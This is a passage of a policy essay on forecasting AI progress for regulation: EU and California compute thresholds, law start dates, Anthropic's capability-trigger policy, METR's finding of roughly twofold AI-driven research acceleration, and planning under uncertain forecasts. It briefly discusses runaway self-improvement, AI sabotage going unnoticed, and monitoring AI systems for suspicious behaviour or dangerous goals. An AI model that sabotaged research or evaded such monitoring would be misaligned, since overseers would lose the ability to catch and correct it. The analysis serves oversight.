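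Even the lower growth estimate may be too high. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Four years of 2.5-fold growth would multiply compute by 39, about a seventh of the increase from 4.1-fold growth. The comparison is inexact because the total stock of chips can grow faster than sales for a while after a surge in sales. If the leading companies keep increasing their share of the world's compute, an error in the third link might also offset one in the first.

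Epoch AI built a similar model with different inputs. It projected 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by the start of 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. If the count rose steadily between the last two dates, it would reach about 140 at the end of 2028, near the top of Kumar and Manning's range. Both models are based on Epoch AI's database of notable AI models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

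Epoch AI also ran a conservative and an aggressive scenario. The table shows three of the inputs for 2030 and the resulting count.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest computing cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released that year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10²⁶ FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

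Between the extremes, the cost of the largest cluster differs 33-fold but the count differs only ninefold, even with all three inputs moving together. At first, the count depends mostly on the number of models near the largest run, because only those are close to 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2030 that number hardly matters, and the count depends more on how many models developers release and how they spread their compute among them. Using the spread from an unusual year can change the count by up to a factor of two. The efficiency of chips and the length of training runs make little difference.

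Epoch AI tested its method on past years. Using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 at four thresholds and was wrong by five models on average. Using data up to 2019, it was wrong by 8.5. However, the test extended the past trend in training compute without deriving that trend from investment, so it provides little evidence about errors in the earliest steps of the forecast.

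The forecast that a fixed line at 10²⁵ FLOP will cover more than a hundred models doesn't depend on rapid growth. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above that line by mid-2025, and another 22 that might be. According to its *Data on AI Models*, developers released about two such models a month in 2024. At that pace, the total would reach about 117 by the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. Reaching the top of the range would take 6.5 new models a month.

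The true number could be higher than any of these figures because the database leaves out many models that are not notable. Epoch AI warns that the database may contain only a quarter or fewer of all models trained with two or three orders of magnitude less compute than the largest run. If the largest run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, the EU threshold will be nearly four orders of magnitude below it by 2028.

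Outsiders also have trouble telling which models are above the threshold. Only nine of the 33 estimates on Epoch AI's list count as high-precision. Epoch AI inferred some of the others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose compute was known. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. Twelve of the 33 models have estimates within a factor of 2.2 of the threshold. A regulator can require developers to report the real figure, but anyone forecasting the regulator's workload has to start from estimates like these.

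The Commission's model evaluation unit, which would handle that workload, had only 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Without more staff, Kumar and Manning's forecast would mean three to nine models per person by the end of 2028, though many of those models will be old and some will be out of use.

### A threshold that moves with the largest model

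Kumar and Manning also counted models relative to the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of that run's compute would apply to 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest stays steady because growth in compute raises their total and average use by the same factor. Suppose all training runs in a year use 100 units of compute, the largest uses 10, and the 15 models within a factor of ten of it use 60 in total, an average of 4 each. If compute then grows fivefold and developers divide it in the same way, those models use 300 units, an average of 20 each, and there are still 15. As long as the division stays the same, even a large error in the forecast growth rate doesn't change the forecast number of models.

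The number depends on how developers divide their compute. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 have from 3 to 56 models this close to the largest run. A relative threshold will cover hardly any other developers if a few companies pull far ahead, but it will cover far more than 16 models if many companies train at nearly the same scale.

A relative threshold would also stop covering models of a given size as the largest training run grew. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, the law would stop covering new models the size of Grok 4 once somebody trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At fivefold annual growth, that would take about 17 months, and a model the size of Grok 4 would be no less dangerous by then unless defences had improved. Developers could not be sure in advance whether the law would cover them, because that would depend on what their rivals trained. The regulator would also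 need to know the size of the largest run anywhere, and most leading companies no longer publish the size of their runs.

This kind of threshold suits a regulator that has a fixed number of staff and wants to examine the most advanced models, but it is a poor way to monitor a danger that begins at a particular level of capability.

### Dangerous models below the line

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years. If it falls tenfold a year, the capability will take 10²³. The compute needed would drop below the EU's threshold after about two years in the first case and one year in the second. The higher estimates of algorithmic progress apply to capabilities that some model already has.

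No single compute threshold can both keep the number of covered models roughly steady and keep covering the same capability. For the first goal, a regulator would have to raise the threshold about fivefold a year, in line with the largest training runs. For the second, it would have to lower the threshold at least threefold a year to match algorithmic progress. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, the thresholds after three years would be about 10²⁸ and 4 × 10²⁴, more than 3,000 times apart. If algorithmic progress were tenfold a year, they would be 125,000 times apart.

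France and Germany can therefore call the EU threshold too low while others worry that it will soon be too high, and both can be right about the trends. Lowering the threshold would also bring in many models quickly. If progress is tenfold a year, a threshold that began at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 10²³ after three years, and Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models above that level in May 2025.

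In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers what this means for a government that might one day want to stop dangerous training altogether. Barnett imagines a law much stricter than any now in force. It would ban training above a set amount of compute, require owners to move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and rely on other countries doing the same.

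Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a dangerous model, which undermines a legal limit on training compute in two ways. Developers may be able to train such a model within the limit, which would force the government to lower the limit. They may also be able to train it on a cluster so small that nobody is monitoring it. Distributed training, which splits one run across many separate clusters, makes the second problem worse. If a single consumer graphics card eventually became enough to train a dangerous model, controlling compute would no longer be feasible.

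Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government could, with great effort, regain control of smuggled or hidden chips. No one knows what level of progress would be too much, either. Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal, starting with measures such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and requiring developers to report what their models can do.

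The case for acting early is strongest for these cheaper measures, which remain useful if dangerous models arrive later than expected. It is weaker for a strict threshold, because uncertainty about where the point of no return lies justifies caution in any year and so cannot help a government choose the year or the compute number.

A government that limited the compute researchers use for experiments might slow the erosion but probably wouldn't stop it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute reported in the paper that introduced it, then checked whether researchers could still have made the improvement under various limits. Even a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out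 only about half of them, as would a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no training compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculations.

These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at full scale, so the real requirements were higher. Among improvements that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett estimates that if the trends continue, the typical improvement of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. A limit might then slow research more than it would have in the past. But researchers with less compute would probably learn to manage with smaller experiments, and might find methods that make small training runs more powerful.

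### Compute spent on running models

SB 53 counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning. But the total does not include the compute used to run the finished model (inference).

Suppose, for illustration, that letting a model work 100 times as long on each problem improves it as much as training it with ten times the compute. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could then match one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP while staying well below California's threshold. The real tradeoff differs between tasks.

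The scope for this is probably growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, the capacity to run agents would grow a hundredfold in about three years.

Barnett points out that running a model for long enough to make it dangerous may take a large cluster, which a government could already be monitoring. The revoked American order partly provided for this by requiring reports on very large clusters. This protection ends once somebody trains a model that is dangerous without the extra running time, since a leading model that may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

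Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of this and still defend them as a first filter. Developers can calculate training compute before a model is finished, it is hard to hide, and more of it tends to make models more capable. On this view, a threshold that looks too low may still work as intended, because closer tests can clear the harmless models it catches, with some lost time for the developer and the regulator.

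The EU Act partly follows this logic. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. The defence is weaker in California, where a model is classed as a frontier model based on compute alone, so one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is outside the law regardless of its abilities.

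How well the European version works depends on whether anyone applies the second filter. According to LexisNexis, the Commission's priorities for 2026 include the review of the compute threshold, but the Commission has put off further work on the criteria for systemic risk. With 36 people to evaluate models, it may find it hard to look for dangerous models below the threshold as well as examine those above it.

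### Start dates

A law's start date depends on forecasts of what AI will be able to do by then and how long companies and regulators need to prepare. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, but the independent audits it requires do not begin until 2028. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, such as software that sorts job applications or marks exams. The table shows how much time horizons would grow over each period if they doubled every seven months or every 3.6 months, METR's recent estimate.

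| Rule | Period | Months | Growth, 3.6-month doubling | Growth, seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Signing to start | about 12 | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Illinois audits | Signing to first audits | about 18 | 32-fold | 6-fold |
| EU, separate high-risk systems | Old start date to new one | 16 | 22-fold | 5-fold |
| EU, high-risk AI inside products | Old start date to new one | 12 | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |

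Measured time horizons grew about 5.6-fold in the year to November 2026, which is between the two estimates for a 12-month wait, though the tasks used to measure them changed. New York's legislators were therefore writing rules for models that could handle tasks several times as long as the models they knew could.

The wait for compulsory audits in Illinois is riskier. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect if there is no deliberate slowdown, the first audits will start after the period when outside scrutiny of AI companies mattered most. If it arrives in the 2030s, the delay will have done little harm and given auditors time to learn a job that hardly anyone has done.

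When the European Commission proposed delaying the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, it noted that they were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Parliament approved the delay on 16 June 2026, less than seven weeks before the first deadline, according to the Council of the EU. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that the new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027. The new date for AI inside products is 2 August 2028.

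The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Legislators had mainly underestimated how long people would take to prepare them, rather than how fast AI would advance. The Commission had first proposed starting the duties some months after it confirmed that standards were available, with the new dates as the latest possible start. The duties would then have started sooner if the standards had arrived early, but companies would not have known in advance when the duties would begin. The final law uses fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but could fail again if the standards are late.

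In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. In her view, the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. The delay also postpones the cost to companies without reducing it. Mills cites the Commission's estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain systems.

Fast growth in time horizons is a weak argument against this delay. When a program unfairly rejects an applicant, the harm is no greater because AI's time horizon on software tasks has grown from five hours to 27. The total harm depends more on how many employers and schools adopt such programs during the extra 16 months. Longer time horizons matter more for the rules on the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU did not postpone its powers to enforce those rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate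 models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The law that delayed the high-risk rules also added a ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban takes effect in December 2026, only about six months after Parliament's vote, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The harm was already happening, so legislators did not have to forecast it, and a ban on a specific use can take effect without years of work on technical standards.

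## Company safety policies that depend on capability triggers

An AI company can rewrite its own safety policy in weeks, while a legislature can take a year to change a compute threshold. The company can also tie its duties to what a model can do instead of the compute used to train it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July.

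### The forecast inside a trigger

Under a trigger policy, a company tests its models at intervals and compares the results with an early warning threshold. This is set below the capability threshold, the level of ability that would be dangerous. When a model reaches the early warning threshold, the company starts preparing stronger security or safeguards, which must be working by the time a model reaches the capability threshold. Someone has to decide how far apart to set the two thresholds, and the right distance depends on how fast models will improve.

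Let M be that distance in orders of magnitude of effective compute, g the growth in orders of magnitude a year, I the interval between tests and L the lead time. In the worst case, a model passes the early warning threshold just after a test, and the company finds out only at the next one. To be sure of having the safeguards in time, the company needs

M ≥ g × (I + L)

Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the company tests every six months, and the safeguard takes a year to build. The thresholds must then be 18 months of growth apart, which is 1.76 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 58. If progress is twice as fast, models will cross the gap in nine months, and the company may have only three months to build the safeguard. If progress is half as fast, the gap will last three years, and the safeguard will be ready at least a year and a half before the company needs it.

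Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required the company to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and leave a sixfold margin below the dangerous level. At 15-fold annual growth, a fourfold increase takes about six months and a sixfold one about eight, so in the worst case Anthropic would have had less than two months to prepare.

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to say how large the margin should be. Staff were to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. Anthropic also extended the interval for testing improvements made after pre-training from three months to six, because frequent tests had left its teams too little time to develop better ones. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model without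 stronger safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This standard still implies a forecast, but it doesn't include a number that anyone could check.

Other companies chose different intervals. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023) called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Its early warning tests were meant to show when a model might reach a threshold before the next round of testing. These tests account for I in the formula but not L. Both companies have since rewritten their frameworks, so these figures describe only their earlier designs.

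An interval measured in effective compute gets shorter automatically when progress speeds up. At 15-fold annual growth, OpenAI's doubling takes about three months and Google DeepMind's sixfold increase takes about eight. If progress were twice as fast, both times would halve. Anthropic now uses calendar intervals, publishing a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its precautions against them every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks in certain areas. These extra analyses matter most when progress is fast, but they depend on Anthropic noticing the change.

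### A threshold for research that speeds itself up

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that automates AI research. A company can reach it in two ways, one of which is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.

The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

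In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of this growth into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold.

Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to meet this definition. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so overall progress rises by less than their output does. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, although others at METR disagreed.

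For the same reason, researchers' productivity could provide an earlier warning. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4. An early warning threshold at that level would have started preparations about seven months before Anthropic declared the doubling threshold met, but such self-reports are unreliable. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might make sense, but it has not set any for automated research. METR calls the doubling threshold itself an early warning threshold, which fits because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement.

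Anthropic changed the definition in July 2026. The threshold is no longer met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI kept it steady, Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because the shortage might continue to cancel out AI's contribution. The revised threshold is better at detecting runaway progress, but it is a weaker measure of how much of the research people have handed over to AI. That handover also matters for safety, since people who no longer do the work themselves may find it harder to notice sabotage.

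### What Anthropic reported in August

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

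The second report came out on 14 August and covered models as of 15 July. According to rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, and models had reached the ceiling of its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. In the public report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but not yet twofold.

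The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative for the public than "less than two".

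The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate of 1.97 was to 2. If that estimate was about as uncertain as METR's later benchmark estimate, there was a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but it would still be higher than a reader of the public statement would have assumed.

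In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low. METR also thought it plausible, though this was not its main view, that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

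### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reviewed the Risk Report as part of a larger investigation published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

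The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

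METR judged, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far this applies to messier work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Several forecasters shortened their timelines as a result.

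Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, say whether they depended on redacted evidence and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers can therefore see the benchmark estimate and how it changes under other assumptions, but they have to take the 80% largely on trust. Anthropic did not immediately comment on the findings when the Associated Press asked (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

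### Above or below two?

The policy requires a yes or no, but METR's estimate is a range that includes 2. A log-normal distribution fitted to that range gives the probability that the true acceleration is above 2. The range of 1.5 to 2.8 implies a log-scale standard deviation of ln(2.8/1.5)/3.92, or 0.159. If the median is 1.9, then 2 is ln(2/1.9)/0.159 = 0.32 standard deviations above it, and the probability is 37%.

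Small changes in the assumptions move this probability a long way:

| Assumption | Chance that Anthropic passes the test |
|---|---|
| Median of 1.9 | 37% |
| Median of 2.05, the middle of METR's interval on a logarithmic scale | 56% |
| METR's overall judgement of "around twice" | about 50% |
| Median of 1.9, but AI's share alone must double the pace | 14% |
| Median of 1.9, but the fastest earlier period was 20% above the average | 7% |
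| Median of 1.4, from the data on all developers | 1% |

Every calculation except the one in the third row uses the same standard deviation. The second row uses the same interval as the first and changes only the centre of the curve, because METR's interval is not symmetrical around 1.9 on a logarithmic scale. That change alone moves the answer from "probably not" to "probably yes".

The fourth and fifth rows show how much the policy's wording matters. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of 1.72. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% easily meets that requirement. Under a stricter policy that required AI alone to double the pace, the overall acceleration would have to be 2.25-fold at the same 80% share.

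METR's baseline also differs from the one in the policy. METR compared recent progress with the average rate over about a year and a half, while Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest rate the company sustained without significant help from AI. If that rate were, for illustration, 20% higher than METR's average, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The public evidence does not include the rate Anthropic would use.

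More data of the same kind would settle the question only slowly. If the true figure were 1.9, showing with 95% confidence that it was below 2 would take about 26 times as much independent data. A company releases only a few models a year, so the acceleration would probably have changed by the time it had enough data. The company therefore has to decide how much doubt to accept, and the policy does not specify a probability. If missing a real crossing would do twice as much harm as a false alarm, the company should treat the threshold as met whenever the chance of a crossing is above one in three.

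Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This conclusion is a reasonable reading of METR's overall judgement, but the published benchmark figures alone do not establish it.

### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Anthropic's position changed within about two weeks. Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus that described the company's risks to investors ahead of its planned public share sale. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

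A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not believe the model had met the threshold, but said this was uncertain. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Zinner points out that these statements are compatible with the prospectus, because they concern a single model, while the prospectus describes where Anthropic expects its research to go.

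A good argument for letting an expectation trigger the policy is that by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. Nearly four months passed between 15 July, when METR thinks the threshold had plausibly been crossed, and Anthropic's determination. At the recent pace, time horizons would more than double over that period. A company that waited until the evidence was beyond doubt would apply its precautions even later.

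But outsiders cannot check the expectation, because METR's list of redacted evidence includes forecasts for future models, and Anthropic has not said publicly which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. "If-then" commitments were supposed to reduce the need for forecasts, yet Anthropic declared this threshold met based on a forecast that outsiders cannot score. If it published the benchmark scores it expects over the next six months, with ranges, outsiders could at least check its judgement afterwards.

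### What follows from a yes

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop training. Under its policy, it plans to:

- Carry out ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers.
- Keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.
- Test its models systematically for dangerous goals, including by examining their internal workings.
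- Get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.
- Report on all of this, with at least one independent expert reviewing the reports.

Many of these measures would be useful even if the true acceleration were 1.7, so a false alarm does relatively little harm. A missed crossing could delay both the monitoring and the outside review.

External review is the clearest obligation, but even here it is unclear which model would make a full review compulsory. A full review is required when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and redactions prevent outsiders from judging the report's conclusions. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold for automated research. A model can cross that threshold by being able to replace every researcher, but the threshold can also be met through the company's pace of progress,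 which is not a property of any particular model. Anthropic says that it has met the threshold but that its newest released model has not, and that it is still working out what this determination implies. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

Anthropic announced on 2 April 2026 that it had launched its ambitious security projects, seven months before it declared the threshold met in November 2026. Whether that was early enough depends on how long the work takes. If defending a model against the most capable attackers takes two years, work that began in April 2026 will finish in April 2028, almost a year and a half after the declaration. To finish by November 2026, Anthropic would have had to begin in November 2024.

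The policy also recommends that all developers in the industry at this threshold should be able to make a strong case that not even a leading state could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. Meeting this standard would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND. Anthropic treats the standard as a goal but says it cannot commit to meeting it alone.

### The promise to pause

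Before February 2026, Anthropic had made a much stronger commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy removed it. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor, and a board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance.

Anthropic argues in the policy that total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The company that stopped also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so its decision to drop the promise rested on a forecast about rivals.

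Anthropic's decision to promise a pause also depended on forecasts, though the company did not set them out in this form. A company can make such a promise with little competitive risk if it expects to finish its safeguards before it reaches the threshold or soon after. Otherwise, it needs rivals that are far behind or that will stop too. Suppose a company reaches the threshold when its safeguards need another six months and its nearest rival is two months behind. If the company pauses and the rival does not, the rival will take the lead after two months and keep it for at least the other four. A law requiring every developer to meet the same standard would remove this problem, so the promise was also less risky for a company that expected governments to act in time.

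Those expectations looked much weaker by 2026. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-funded leading developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic must then at least match their precautions,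 and delay until it does.

Both commitments depend on forecasts of what other companies will build, which those companies try to keep secret. The second also requires good behaviour from all of them. If four such competitors each had an independent 80% chance of being able to make a convincing case, the chance that all four could would be 41%. Neither commitment covers the situation that led Anthropic to change the policy, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases.

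Critics doubt that Anthropic would slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the company will not do so on its own, and that it told investors it would lose to rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that one of the company's calls for a slowdown came three days after a call to go public. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety policies, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 for the 2023 policy to 1.9 for the new one, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*.

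The new policy makes the company disclose more. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he values them because Anthropic revealed alarming things about itself that it could have kept quiet. Without the reports, METR would have had no public statement to compare with the private figures. But disclosure helps only if somebody can act on it, and METR has no power to stop a training run.

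The case against the change is strongest where forecasts about rivals fulfil themselves, as in Arun's example of companies that each speed up because they expect the others to. A company that keeps an unconditional promise gives its rivals some reason to expect that it won't speed up. Any forecast of whether those rivals would respond by stopping or by taking the lead has almost no record to draw on, because no leading developer has yet paused long enough to test it.

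## Choosing plans that tolerate wrong forecasts

Planners can choose plans that do less harm when their forecasts are wrong, though they can't make the forecasts accurate. The simplest first step is to compare the losses from being ready too early with those from being ready too late.

### The cost of being early or late

Suppose a safeguard costs E for every month it stands ready before the danger arrives, and every month of danger without it costs L. Moving the planned date back by a month saves E if the danger has not arrived by then, and costs L if it has. On the best date the two balance:

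P × L = (1 − P) × E, so P = E/(E + L)

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the planner should aim for the 10th percentile of the forecast, which is the date by which there is a 10% chance that the danger has arrived. The median is the right target only if being late and being early are equally bad.

*Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) treats choosing a single number from a forecast as a decision that depends on the harm errors would do. The mean is best if the loss grows with the square of the error, the median if it grows in proportion to the error's size, and some other percentile if errors in one direction do more harm. Electricity grid operators can use the same rule to decide how much reserve power to hold, according to *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015).

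The rule can lead people with different forecasts to set similar deadlines. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for the automated coder were 26 months apart, but their 10th percentiles, January and June 2027, were only five months apart. If both thought being late was nine times as bad as being early, they would use their 10th percentiles as deadlines. For a safeguard that takes two years to build, both would have to start at once and would still expect a fair chance of being late.

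People don't follow such rules naturally. In experiments where participants play a shopkeeper who must order stock before knowing demand, they order too close to the average demand, even when the costs clearly favour ordering more or less. Planners may likewise choose dates too close to the median forecast date.

### Where the rule is weakest

When lateness would be very harmful, the date by which a safeguard should be ready depends on the early tail of the forecast. The table shows this date, in months from now, for three log-normal forecasts. All have a median of three years, and the headings give the range that covers 80% of each forecast.

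| Cost of lateness relative to earliness | Percentile | 1.6 to 5.7 years | 1.1 to 8.4 years | 0.6 to 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50th | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 times | 25th | 26 | 21 | 16 |
| 9 times | 10th | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| 99 times | 1st | 11 | 6 | 2 |

Three forecasters who agree on the median date can still differ by almost a year about the deadline. The less certain a forecaster is, the sooner they have to prepare, so uncertainty about timing is a poor reason to wait.

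It is also hard to tell whose tail estimates are right. If events arrived before a forecaster's 10th percentile date 20% of the time, it would take about 70 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. Hardly anyone has that many resolved forecasts about AI, and the ones that exist often share the same mistake.

The rule also assumes that each month of delay does the same harm. If a single lapse does all the harm, as when somebody steals a model, the planner should compare the monthly cost of protection with the harm multiplied by the chance that the danger arrives in the coming month. Security that costs $10 million a month and prevents a theft costing $1 billion should be in place once that chance reaches 1%. The planner needs only a short-range forecast if the security is quick to set up, but has to forecast that monthly chance two years ahead if setup takes two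 years.

### What climate planners learned

Engineers preparing for climate change used to work through a chain of steps much like the one from chips to dangerous capabilities. They started with assumptions about population and economic growth, then worked through emissions, a global climate model, regional weather and river flows to the height of a flood wall. In 2010 the climate adaptation researchers Robert Wilby and Suraje Dessai called the result a "cascade of uncertainty". Each step has several plausible versions, so the range of possible local effects widens along the chain. Six steps with three versions each produce 729 combinations.

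The full range exaggerates the likely error, because independent mistakes partly cancel. It is still too wide for an engineer to use in deciding how high to build. Wilby and Dessai recommended starting with the measures a town could take and then using the climate scenarios to find out when each one would fail. They favoured measures that bring some benefit however the climate changes.

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, makes a procedure out of this. The analysts:

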